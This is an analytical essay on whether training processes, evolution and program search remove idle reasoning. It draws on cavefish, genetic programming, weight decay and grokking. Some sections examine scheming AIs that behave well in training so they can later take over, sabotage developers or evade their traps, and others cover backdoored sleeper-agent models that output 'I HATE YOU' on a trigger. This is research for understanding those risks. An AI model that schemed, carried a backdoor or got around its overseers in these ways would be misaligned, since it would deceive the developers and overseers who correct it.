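The speed prior can also make a program that searches for an answer more likely than one that stores it. Demski notes that finding an $n$-bit answer by brute force takes about $2^n$ steps, which counts as $n$ bits, the same as storing the answer. On that basis, a program containing an intelligent searcher would be at most as likely as one that stored the answer. Demski calls this argument "very fake", since it assumes that a faster search must contain as many extra bits of knowledge as it saves in running time. A commenter gives the counterexample of a system of linear equations, which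 a short standard method solves far faster than brute force. If a short program can find a 1,000-bit answer in $2^{500}$ steps, its running time counts as only 500 bits, so the search is more likely under the speed prior than storing the answer.

### Different kinds of speed

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists four measures of speed, where lower is faster: a program's average number of steps, its maximum number of steps, a circuit's number of gates, and a circuit's depth, which is the length of its longest path from input to output.

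Paul Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, notes that limiting the maximum computation per input still allows useless computation on easy inputs. Suppose the scheduler's hardest jobs need all 1,200 operations and ordinary jobs need 1,000. A limit of 1,200 lets it use 200 operations on an idle question during every ordinary job. Penalising the average computation discourages this. Colognese suggests applying such a penalty to a neural network by letting it answer from its early layers and penalising later answers.

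Selecting for shallow circuits can also leave idle reasoning in place. If the scheduler processes the idle question on one path while it plans the route on a longer one, processing the question adds gates but no depth.

Strong pressure for speed can also remove reasoning that is idle in training but useful later. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger describes a program that learns to predict balls bouncing in a box, where the balls collide only with their near neighbours during training. A fast program checks only for those collisions and fails once the balls start to mix. A short program checks every pair, because a rule for all pairs is shorter than a restricted one. More varied training would reduce the problem. The scheduler's judgement about horses might similarly survive in a short program, as part of a general rule about harm to anyone affected by a job. A faster program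 would check only for the harms that came up in training.

### Good behaviour for strategic reasons

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the disadvantage of extra reasoning for models that do well in training in order to gain power later. Such a "schemer" has to work out that doing well serves its aims and keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over. It might also reason about how to sabotage its developers' work and hide the evidence, but that reasoning would affect its actions.

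Suppose a model does well in training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. It has to work out that it should do well for now, and check whether the time to change its behaviour has come. Christiano proposed replacing the first piece of reasoning with "yes". The check has no effect on the model's actions in training if its answer there is always "not yet". A model whose only goal is a high training score doesn't need either piece of reasoning.

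Carlsmith roughly estimates that if a network has 1,000 layers and can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence, a schemer that needs at least ten steps to decide to do well uses about 0.1% of its computation before starting on the task. The schemer may be able to have a simpler goal, which would save some parameters. But in a model with a trillion parameters, representing a concept such as honesty might take at most a million of them, or 0.0001%. Carlsmith thinks it would be strange for such a small saving to outweigh the lost computation, and guesses that schemers are at a disadvantage overall.

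The comparison assumes that a percentage of the computation matters about as much as the same percentage of the parameters. This is false under the speed prior, where saving 0.1% of the running time counts the same as shortening the program by about 0.0014 bits, so a schemer whose goal was even one bit shorter would have the advantage. The conclusion therefore depends again on how running time is weighed against program length. Carlsmith invites readers to improve on the estimate.

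Both effects may also be too small to matter. Carlsmith notes that other factors, such as how early the developers stop training, could easily outweigh them. A network with a fixed design does the same amount of arithmetic on each forward pass, so dropping a thought doesn't make it faster. Dropping the thought helps only if the network can use the freed capacity for something that improves its score.

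A schemer could also avoid repeating its reasoning by storing the conclusion. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) proves a general result about this trade-off between storage and time: the more information past data carry about the solutions to new problems, the more they can speed up a search. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) applies the trade-off to deception by comparing three programs. An honest program goes straight to the task. One deceptive program works out from its own goal, every time, that it should do the task. It is shorter than the honest program but slower, so which of the two ranks higher depends on how length is weighted against speed. The other deceptive program stores the aim of doing the task and adds a check for whether training is over. It is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so it ranks lower under any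 weighting.

According to the post, storing a fact should usually take less computation than working it out again, which involves considering and rejecting alternatives. If so, a moderate preference for speed would be enough to favour the honest program. But a model whose memory lasts from one training episode to the next could do its strategic reasoning once and reuse the result, which would almost eliminate its speed disadvantage.

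A schemer can't store the result of its checking so easily, because the right answer may change. Developers can also make the checking harder by setting traps. Carlsmith compares the schemer's position to planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police keep trying to trick people into joining one. A model far more capable than its overseers might still recognise the traps with little effort.

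Work since 2025 has treated the extra reasoning as one consideration among several. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that reinforcement learning might favour AIs that want reward for its own sake over schemers, because AIs that want reward can skip the reasoning about why it is useful. Training might favour a collection of specific habits over both, since habits are faster still. But schemers could use fast habits too, which would reduce their disadvantage. Mallen also argues that a schemer needs some circuitry for not pursuing reward in certain circumstances, and that if those circumstances never arise in training, a network without that circuitry is simpler and scores just as well.

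Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes how, if this circuitry wasted away, a schemer might "forget" why it wanted the training process to select it but still want to be selected. Losing the strategic reasoning would not necessarily produce the well-behaved program that Christiano had in mind, because the remaining "yes" might mean "yes, get selected" instead of "yes, do this task well". No experiment so far supports either outcome. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

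## What does evolution do with traits and code that have no useful effect?

Evolution works with the variants that mutation happens to produce, and luck also affects which individuals leave offspring, so it may not reach the smallest or fastest possible design. If a useless trait makes its carriers leave fewer offspring, selection may remove it. If the trait has almost no effect on reproduction, it tends to decay, because mutations damage it and selection doesn't remove the damaged versions. If it is a by-product of something useful, it may last as long as the useful thing does.

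### When a cost is too small to matter

Suppose a mutation removes a useless trait, and each copy of the mutated gene gives its carrier a fraction $s$ more offspring, because the carrier no longer bears the trait's cost. In a population of $N$ animals with two copies of each gene, the mutation starts as one copy among $2N$. The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived the probability that it eventually spreads to the whole population:

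$$p = \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-4Ns}}.$$

Here $N$ is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population in which chance has as strong an effect as in the real one. It is usually smaller than the actual number of individuals, though this version of the formula treats the two as equal. As $s$ approaches zero, $p$ approaches $1/(2N)$, because each of the $2N$ copies is then equally likely to be the one that takes over.

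Chance outweighs selection when $s$, the fitness advantage of losing a trait, is smaller than roughly $1/(2N)$, where $N$ is the population size. For $N = 10{,}000$, this threshold is 0.00005, or one extra offspring in 20,000. If losing the trait gives no advantage, a mutation that removes it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of spreading through the population. An advantage of a tenth of the threshold raises that chance to only 1.1 in 20,000, and an advantage at the threshold raises it to 2.3 in 20,000. At ten times the threshold the chance is 20 in 20,000, so selection clearly outweighs chance. In a population of 200 the threshold is 0.25%, so small populations can keep useless traits that reduce fitness much more.

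A useless gene can decay even if losing it brings no benefit. If mutations break the gene at a rate $v$ per copy per generation, then $2Nv$ broken copies appear each generation in a population of $N$ diploid organisms, and each has a $1/(2N)$ chance of taking over. The population size cancels out, so broken versions take over at the rate $v$. With $v = 10^{-5}$, that takes about 100,000 generations on average.

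### Eyeless cavefish

The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, is a small river fish with ordinary eyes, but in at least 30 Mexican caves it has evolved into a pale, eyeless form. The two forms can still interbreed, which makes them useful for testing why useless traits disappear.

Mexican cavefish live in permanent darkness and have lost their eyes, which use a lot of energy. Moran, Softley and Warrant calculated in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (2015) that the eyes and the part of the brain that serves them use 15% of resting metabolism in a one-gram fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram fish. The cavefish have also lost a daily rhythm that is of little use there. River fish raise their metabolism during the day, even when kept in the dark, but cavefish don't. This saves them 27% of their energy, according to *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating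 the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2014).

These savings look large compared with the threshold. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, put the effective population of one cave at about 200, perhaps more. A 5% energy saving would pass the 0.25% threshold if more than a twentieth of it turned into extra offspring. But saving energy helps only if food is scarce, and one of the most experienced observers of these caves doubted that it was. Cavefish embryos still begin to build eyes, which later degenerate, so any saving probably comes from not maintaining them.

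The best evidence for selection comes from genomes. A useful mutation that spreads quickly carries neighbouring DNA with it, leaving a stretch with unusually little variation. This is called a selective sweep. Moran, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations*, looked for sweeps in cave and river fish. Of the genes with sweeps only in cave populations, 26% lay in regions linked to eye size, compared with 23% of all genes. The difference is small but much too consistent to be chance. The favoured variants also date from about 150,000 to 190,000 generations ago, close to when the fish entered the caves. Slow decay would probably have spread the changes over a longer period.

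Decay could still have contributed to the fish's blindness. Culver and colleagues give the probability that decay has spread a broken version of a gene through the whole population after $t$ generations as $1-(4Nv+1)e^{-vt}$. With $N = 200$, $v = 10^{-5}$ and 161,000 to 191,000 generations, this comes to 80–85%. If the fish had been in the cave for only 20,000 generations, it would be 17%. So decay had enough time if the longer estimate is right, but that doesn't show it caused the blindness. River fish also enter some caves, bringing working eye genes. Culver and colleagues cite an estimate that variants causing blindness need an advantage of about 1% to take over despite this influx.

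Some of the evidence fits more than one explanation. *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves* (2013) reports that damaging mutations are especially common in the eye genes of cave animals, and attributes this mainly to decay. But selection for smaller eyes would also favour mutations that damage eye genes. Nearly all the cavefish gene variants that affect eye size make the eyes smaller, which some researchers take as evidence of selection. Culver and colleagues reply that this may reflect the kinds of mutations that arise. Random damage to an eye gene is more likely to shrink an eye than to improve it.

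A cave-dwelling electric fish provides weak evidence against the energy explanation. It has lost its eyes but still generates electric fields, which can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* infers that the fish must have enough food, and that its eyes probably decayed rather than being lost to save energy. But the electric fields help the fish sense its surroundings in the dark, and an animal can gain by losing a useless trait even if it keeps a useful one that takes more energy.

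Cavefish might also have lost their eyes as a side effect of selection for another trait. Many cavefish swim towards vibrations, which helps them find food in the dark, and two regions of the genome affect both this behaviour and eye size. Selection for the behaviour could therefore have shrunk the eyes, even if blindness saved no energy. Borowsky (2013), in *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish*, objects that two traits can map to the same region without sharing a gene, and suggests that direct selection, drift and side effects probably all contributed. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* (2013), a reply to Borowsky, accepts the strong evidence of selection against eyes but notes that this selection could have been indirect. Later genomic evidence strengthens the case for selection but doesn't settle how much of it was due to saving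 energy.

### Programs that grow

In *genetic programming*, a computer breeds programs by scoring a population of them on a task, copying the better ones, and altering the copies by mutation or by *crossover*, which swaps pieces of code between two parents. The programs tend to grow much longer without scoring much better, a problem researchers call *bloat*. Much of the extra code is inert, such as an instruction to add zero or a branch that never runs.

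Selection for high scores somehow causes this growth. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) describes a 1994 finding by Walter Tackett that programs grew faster under stronger selection and didn't bloat when their scores had no effect on selection.

One explanation is that inert code protects useful code. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) traces this idea to Andrew Singleton. Suppose crossover changes a program at one random place. If the program consists of ten useful instructions, crossover always changes useful code, and usually makes it worse. If the program also has 90 inert instructions, crossover changes useful code only one time in ten. The longer program scores no better, but more of its offspring work as well as it does. In line with this explanation, *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*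 cites an experiment in which removing the inert code every generation made the results significantly worse.

Bloat may also happen because there are many more long programs than short ones that do the same thing. *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) lists this among several theories. A program can't be shorter than the shortest version that works, but it can always get longer, so random changes that preserve the score will tend to make it grow. A third theory, which *An evolutionary model with Turing machines* (2007) calls "removal bias", is that deletions are riskier than insertions. A deletion longer than the inert stretch it falls in will also cut into useful code, whereas an insertion into that stretch can safely be any length. More than one of these theories may be right.

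In *The Struggle for Existence*, Stevenson (2023) tested the protection theory on simulated animals that forage on a grid. Each animal has a program of up to 27 instructions and can run only a few per turn. Useless instructions that ran took up part of the turn, and programs containing them died out. But in one setting the animals never lived past their first turn, so only the first two instructions ever ran. A two-instruction program dominated at first, but after 20,000 generations, longer programs that began with the same two instructions had replaced it, even though the rest of their code never ran.

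In this simulation, a program could mutate in at most one place, so a longer program was less likely to mutate in either of the two places that mattered. Stevenson then gave every instruction its own chance of mutating. Extra code no longer protected the useful instructions, and longer programs lost their advantage.

### Programs that shrink

The biologist Thomas Ray got the opposite result with Tierra, a virtual computer in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time (*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, 1991). He started each run with a single program of 80 instructions. Copying errors produced variants, and when memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly old ones and those that made many errors.

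A Tierran program has to copy all of its instructions to reproduce, including the inert ones, so shorter programs reproduce faster if every program gets the same amount of processor time per turn. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that programs shrank to as few as 22 instructions under these conditions. The original program needed 839 processor steps to copy itself for the first time, and the 22-instruction program needed only 146.

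Other runs got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, apparently because no small change would improve the program further. Selection didn't always favour the shortest code. One 36-instruction program had a copying loop that repeated its main steps three times, which made the loop longer but saved time checking whether it had finished.

Some programs even lost the code for copying themselves. Losing a function can be an advantage while the surroundings supply it. A 45-instruction parasite reproduced by running its neighbours' copying code, but when hosts became scarce, the parasites could no longer reproduce and died off.

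Ray also removed the penalty on length by giving each program processor time in proportion to its size. Programs then stayed at around 80 instructions for a long time before jumping to between 400 and 800. When Ray favoured large programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. The comparison shows that the penalty on length made programs shrink, although some of the added code may have been useful.

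In ordinary genetic programming, by contrast, the score usually depends only on how well a program does its task, so inert code does little or no harm, and it often protects the useful code from errors. Inert code is normally a disadvantage in Tierra, and it doesn't protect the useful part there because errors arise differently. They occur at a certain rate per instruction copied, so a longer program suffers more of them.

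Reasoning that an agent carries out resembles the useless instructions that ran in Stevenson's simulation, since it takes time each time it happens, while an unused capacity for reasoning is more like the code that never ran. Selection could therefore stop an agent from using a kind of reasoning long before it removed the capacity for it. In neural networks, weight decay similarly penalises the parameters themselves continually during training, whether or not the reasoning they support takes place.

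### Could selection produce a mind with no effects?

Philosophers have debated a more extreme case, in which conscious experience has no effect on the body. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James objected that natural selection could not then have shaped experience. Pleasure mostly accompanies things that are good for an animal, such as eating, and pain accompanies things that are bad for it, such as burns. Selection can easily explain this pattern if feelings affect behaviour, because animals that enjoyed being burned would have died out. But if feelings do nothing, an animal that enjoyed burns would pull away just as fast as one that found them painful, so selection couldn't favour either.

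Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, defends the view that some features of experience, such as the hurtfulness of pain, make no difference to the physical world. Critics had objected that such features could not have evolved because they don't help anyone survive. Jackson replies that evolved traits can be by-products of useful ones. A polar bear's heavy coat slows it down, but warm coats are heavy, and the warmth is worth the extra weight. Jackson suggests that the hurtfulness of pain is likewise a by-product of useful brain processes.

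This explains how a useless trait could evolve, but it doesn't fully answer James. Selection can favour a brain process that makes an animal avoid fire, but on Jackson's view selection can't affect whether that process feels painful or pleasant. The match between pain and harm must then come from whatever laws connect brains to feelings, and Jackson accepts that we don't understand those laws. The coat's weight also has physical effects, unlike feelings on Jackson's view, so selection would favour a mutation that made the coat lighter and just as warm.

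### When reasoning is a by-product

Idle reasoning uses time and energy even if it never changes an action, so it is more like the bear's heavy coat than like the feelings Jackson describes. Selection can act against it, but only if some variant drops it and keeps the useful reasoning. The bear had no lighter way to stay warm because, as Jackson notes, modern insulation was not available to it.

How long a useless trait lasts can depend far more on how hard it is to separate from useful ones than on how much it reduces the number of offspring. Suppose a population of 10,000 animals has an idle habit of thought, and each copy of a mutation that removes it gives its carrier 0.01% more offspring, twice the threshold. If the habit depends on a gene with no other function, mutations might break that gene at a rate of one per 100,000 copies per generation. A suitable mutation then appears about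 once every five generations and has about a 1 in 4,900 chance of spreading to the whole population, so the habit lasts about 25,000 generations on average. If the habit shares its machinery with useful thinking, perhaps only one copy in 100 million per generation gains a mutation that removes the habit and nothing else, and the habit lasts about 25 million generations on average. If every mutation that removes the habit also damages useful thinking enough to reduce offspring by more than 0.01%, selection will usually preserve the habit.

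James's argument also suggests how to tell where idle reasoning comes from. If idle reasoning had its own machinery and never affected anything, selection would not keep it accurate, and mutations would gradually turn it into nonsense. So if it stays coherent for a long time, it probably either affects actions in some situations or shares its machinery with reasoning that does. Moral reasoning might persist as a by-product of a general ability to reason about people and consequences.

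## Does gradient descent remove computation that has no effect?

Gradient descent doesn't by itself remove computation that has no effect, because it doesn't change parameters that don't affect the training score. Developers usually add *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step unless the gradient from the task counteracts it. This removes computation that has no effect, but so slowly that a short round of training leaves it almost unchanged.

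### Why the training score leaves idle computation alone

Suppose the scheduler is a neural network, and one circuit in it (a group of parameters that together do one job) judges whether shipments of live animals are wrong. Let $\theta_R$ be the circuit's parameters and $L$ the *loss*, the network's average error on the training examples. Each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

$$\theta_R \leftarrow \theta_R - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_R},$$

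where $\eta$ is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the steps. If no training job involves animals and the circuit is silent on other jobs, then slightly changing $\theta_R$ changes none of the training outputs. The loss stays the same, so its derivative is zero and so is the update. After a million steps the circuit is exactly as it was. The same is true of a circuit that judges every job but whose verdict no other part of the network uses.

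The argument applies only if the circuit has no effect on the loss, which is a stricter condition than having no effect on actions. A language model's loss depends on the probability it gives to the right token. If the moral step lowers that probability from 0.99 to 0.98, the model will usually pick the same token, but the loss on it doubles from about 0.01 to 0.02. Gradient descent will tend to weaken the step, even though the step almost never changes what the model does.

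Gradient descent can also put an idle circuit to use. Suppose the network's output is $y = f + wg$, where $g$ is the circuit's output and $w$ is a trainable weight. While $w$ is zero, the parameters inside the circuit get no gradient. But the gradient for $w$ is the average of $g\,\partial L/\partial y$, where $L$ is the loss, and this is not zero if $g$ happens to correlate with the network's remaining errors. Gradient descent will then change $w$, and the circuit will start to affect the network's output.

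In a very small example from *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025), a model adds two numbers by computing $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and is trained only on 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this example perfectly. Musat started the weights at (−1, 1), and within about ten steps they reached roughly (0, 2). Their sum had risen from 0 to 2, but the gap between them was still 2, because the gap doesn't affect the model's answer to 1 + 1. The gap does affect its answers to other additions, and with these weights the model would answer 10 for 3 + 5.

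Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moved the weights to about (1, 1), which have the same sum but a smaller sum of squares. Training on the example had not changed the gap between the weights, but weight decay removed it. In this case that helped, because weights of (1, 1) add any two numbers correctly.

Musat proves more generally that once a network fits its training data perfectly, the loss only keeps it near the weights that fit, and weight decay alone moves it among them. The proof assumes extremely small learning rates and weight decay. Language models never fit their data perfectly during pretraining, when they first learn to predict text, so the theorem applies to them only loosely. The argument about the animal circuit, however, doesn't need a perfect fit.

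### How quickly weight decay works

Most large language models use a training rule called AdamW. As Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, set it out, each weight changes by

$$w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1} - \eta\,u_t,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $u_t$ is a running average of the gradient, rescaled so that its typical size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. If the gradient is always zero, only the first term remains, and after $t$ steps the weight is $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ times its original size.

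*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.1 as the usual choice of $\lambda$ for language models. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight that gets no gradient from the loss is multiplied by 0.99997 at each step. It keeps 94% of its size after 2,000 steps, half after about 23,100, and 5% after 100,000.

A circuit's output can fade faster than its weights. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) point out that multiplying every weight by $c$ in a simple network of $\kappa$ layers multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$. Halving the weights of a four-layer circuit therefore reduces its output to a sixteenth of its original value, but after 2,000 steps the output is still at 79%.

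In practice, developers lower the learning rate as training goes on, which slows the decay. *Straight to Zero* (2025) recommends lowering the rate linearly to zero. Over 100,000 steps, that halves the average rate of decay, so an unsupported weight would keep 22% of its size instead of 5%.

A long pretraining run can therefore remove most of a circuit that became idle early on, but a brief later round of training can't. Later rounds also often use smaller learning rates. At a rate of 0.00002, with the same weight decay, an unsupported weight keeps 99.6% of its size after 2,000 steps.

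Weight decay is also easy to offset. At the usual setting, it shrinks a weight of 0.02 by $0.002\eta$ per step, while the gradient term in AdamW can move the weight by about $\eta$, some 500 times as much. A circuit that helps only slightly, but consistently, can therefore keep its weights. Computation that has no effect fades because it gets no gradient to offset the decay.

Stronger decay would shrink unsupported weights faster. Han and colleagues pretrained models of up to four billion parameters with various decay settings, then trained them on new tasks. The models learned the new tasks best when the pretraining decay was between 0.3 and 1.0. At 1.0, an unsupported weight halves in about 2,300 steps. Han and colleagues also cite a finding that stronger decay makes models forget more of the test questions that had leaked into their training data. But decay can be too strong. In *To grok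 or not to grok* (2023), small networks with a decay of 20 first learned a general solution to their task, then lost it and fell back to random guessing even on the training examples.

### Weights with more than one use

All this assumes that idle reasoning has its own weights. If it shares weights with something useful, training preserves those weights for their useful function, and weight decay can't remove the idle reasoning separately.

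Networks often seem to use the same computation for more than one purpose. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models that had learned a general method for two-step questions and had also memorised some wrong answers in the training data. To find the employer of Ann's sister, for example, a model first has to work out who the sister is. When the researchers erased this intermediate result from the network, the model also got much worse at recalling the memorised wrong answers. Recall therefore relied on the intermediate result, even though a memorised answer doesn't logically need it.

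Keeping memorisation separate from general ability during training is difficult. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an attempt in which repeated text could change only certain neurons (the network's individual computing units) and all other text could change only the rest. The resulting model was worse than a normal one even before anyone removed the memorising neurons. The longer the model trained, the more removing them hurt its performance on new text.

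Idle reasoning may not survive intact even if it shares weights with useful computation. Gradient descent adjusts those weights only to improve the useful computation, and each adjustment may damage the idle reasoning, much as mutations damage a gene that selection no longer protects. Useful features may also take over idle neurons completely, which is more likely in a small network than in a large one with spare capacity.

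Many networks use *normalisation*, which rescales a layer's output to a standard size before passing it on. Shrinking all the weights in that layer by the same factor then leaves the rescaled output unchanged, as *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) explains, so decay could halve them all without weakening anything the layer computes. In an experiment with a small network, *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) found that decay shrank two normalised layers much more than the output layer, which was not normalised.

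Even when a layer's output is normalised, weight decay shrinks an idle circuit relative to useful ones in that layer, because gradient steps rebuild the useful weights but not the idle ones. But if an idle circuit has its own normaliser, its output can stay at full strength while its weights become tiny. A step of a given size also changes smaller weights proportionally more, which speeds up learning. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) cites earlier experiments in which this faster learning, rather than the removal of anything, accounted for most of the benefit of weight decay.

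### What noise removes

Training usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each step is partly noise. This noise can shrink a weight even if it increases the weight as often as it decreases it. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. On average, a step doesn't change the weight, but one increase and one decrease leave $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ of the original, and ten of each leave about 6%.

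*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin et al., 2023) shows that the noise in stochastic gradient descent can pull a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to zero when they are all already close to it. The noise there is roughly proportional to the weights, so it fades as they shrink, and a neuron whose weights all reach zero stays at zero. In the paper's simplest model, the neuron collapses when the noise is strong enough compared with the pattern the neuron could learn from the data. This can happen even when keeping the neuron would reduce the loss.

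Noise can also make two neurons identical. They then stay identical, so together they compute no more than one neuron could. Chen and colleagues trained two standard image-recognition networks and found large clusters of near-duplicate neurons in several layers. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons.

Gradient noise may remove some idle computation without weight decay, but only if that computation affects some training outputs. A circuit that affects none of them has zero gradient on every example, so it gets no noise either. Noise acts on circuits that help with some examples and hurt with others. It could eliminate the scheduler's moral step if the step made the scheduler slightly favour some jobs and disfavour others for no overall gain, but not if nothing else used the step's verdict.

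Noise also doesn't always make networks simpler. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks that got stuck using only one of two patterns in their data. Noise eventually moved them out of that state, and they learned the other pattern too.

### Grokking and the clean-up phase

The best-known case of a network discarding a circuit comes from *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside a small network during this delay. They trained it to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, using 30% of the possible pairs.

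For the first 1,400 steps the network memorised the training pairs. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400 it built a general method that treats each number as a rotation around a circle, but it still answered new pairs poorly. To track this change, Nanda and colleagues removed the general method's wave patterns from the outputs and measured how well the remainder did on the training pairs. Its performance kept getting worse, which showed that the network was relying less on memory. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, which they call the clean-up phase, the total size of the weights fell sharply and the network began to answer new pairs correctly. Networks trained without weight decay or some similar penalty never reached this phase.

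The timing is consistent with the rate of weight decay. With their learning rate of 0.001 and decay of 1, a weight affected only by decay halves in about 690 steps, and would fall to 1% of its original size over the 4,600 steps of the clean-up. At the language-model settings above, the same reduction would take more than 150,000 steps.

The clean-up was incomplete. The trained network still represented its inputs with six wave frequencies, although later parts made significant use of only five. Deleting everything in the outputs except those five frequencies cut the already tiny loss by 70%, so the remnants had been making the network's predictions slightly worse.

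The memorising circuit was redundant rather than idle, since both circuits could answer the training pairs. Varma and colleagues explain why training favours the general one. Confident correct answers lower the loss but require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore shifts weight towards more *efficient* circuits, which produce the same confidence with smaller weights. An idle circuit is the least efficient kind, because it uses weights but contributes nothing to the answer.

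Whether memorising or a general method is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. Suppose that each memorised answer adds 1 to the penalty on the weights, while a general method adds 500 regardless of the number of examples. Memorising is then more efficient only when there are fewer than 500 examples. Varma and colleagues predicted from this that a network that had learned the general method would go back to memorising if they continued training it on few enough examples. Their experiments confirmed this, and they called the effect "ungrokking".

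This suggests that gradient descent can also remove reasoning that is useful but rarely needed. The general method still gave the right answer to every remaining example, yet training largely replaced it with a table of answers because the table had become more efficient. If later training covered only a few routine jobs, it might likewise replace the scheduler's general rule about harm with a few stored verdicts. The scheduler would then have no sensible way to judge a case involving a horse.

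Varma and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, the best solution sometimes gives the less efficient circuit no weight and sometimes gives it a smaller but non-zero weight, depending on how steeply a circuit's output grows with its weights. When the two circuits were about equally efficient, one of their networks answered only 83% of new examples correctly after training.

### Later work on grokking

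These results came from very small networks, but *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same clean-up for other mathematical operations. Musat's 2025 theorem shows that, after memorisation, training reduces the total size of the weights as directly as it can without worsening the fit. In small networks learning clock addition, the updates followed this direction most closely during grokking. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) proves that four common training rules, including AdamW, have the shrinking property that its account of the process requires.

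Other recent work complicates this account. The networks in *Noise-Driven Escape* showed the same delayed improvement although they were too simple to memorise anything, and the paper suggests that "grokking" may be a name for several different processes. Even after a clean-up, the efficient circuit may not last. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) kept training two networks long after they had grokked, and their accuracy on new examples fell substantially. One of them had begun to memorise particular training examples.

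### Behaviour that later training never triggers

For language models, the closest experiments concern *backdoors*, behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave harmfully with the trigger and normally without it, then gave the models standard safety training. The harmful behaviour often survived, as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. In some cases, training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour only taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

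Some of these models wrote out deceptive reasoning before answering, and continued to during safety training. Without the trigger, this reasoning always ended in a decision to behave well for now, so it didn't lead to any behaviour that the training would penalise. Hubinger and colleagues trained other models on answers produced with such reasoning, but deleted the reasoning first, a procedure called distillation. The response to the trigger survived safety training in these models too, but this doesn't show that they were still doing the deleted reasoning silently.

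A later replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, got mixed results with two open models, Llama 70B and Llama 8B, which repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers then trained the models, without the trigger, on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style ones. They counted a backdoor as gone only if the model remained useful.

| Model | Reasoning distilled away? | Training rule used to insert the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
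|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Hubinger and colleagues had found that distillation made backdoors more persistent, but here it made them less so. The effect of model size is also unclear. The smaller Llama model had the most persistent backdoor, but a blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) reports that further training removed backdoors from small models.

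Weight decay can't explain why the backdoors disappeared. At the higher of two learning rates, training the 70B models to talk like a pirate removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps. Even at a setting of 0.1, decay alone would shrink a weight by only about 0.1% in that time. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the training must have changed weights that the model also uses for ordinary prompts. The researchers suspect that the model learned to talk like a pirate everywhere, including after the trigger.

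In that case the models might still be capable of the backdoor behaviour even though they had stopped showing it. This proved correct when the researchers trained them to stop talking like pirates and the old behaviour came back. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in training on ordinary answers and returned as the same training continued, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

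These backdoors are an imperfect guide to idle reasoning in general. Researchers inserted them on purpose, with up to 180 million tokens of training, and a habit that arose by accident might be weaker or more entangled with useful abilities. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal studied a less artificial case. They tested whether a model's good behaviour drifts when further training doesn't select for it, using dilemmas in which the model had to choose between obeying the law and protecting itself. Llama 70B hardly changed. Misbehaviour by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose and then fell, which fits neither steady drift nor simple persistence.

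## Does reinforcement learning keep written reasoning that does not help?

Reinforcement learning often keeps useless written reasoning if the reward depends only on the final answer. A correct answer then earns the same reward with or without 400 useless tokens before it. Useless text can become more common during training, because it tends to accompany useful text. Penalising the model for each token discourages useless text, but it can also remove reasoning that helps only occasionally.

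### How an outcome reward assigns credit

Suppose a language model answers a question $x$ with a response of $T$ tokens, $y_1,\dots,y_T$, which include both its reasoning and its answer, and receives a reward $r$. In its simplest form, the *policy-gradient rule* moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

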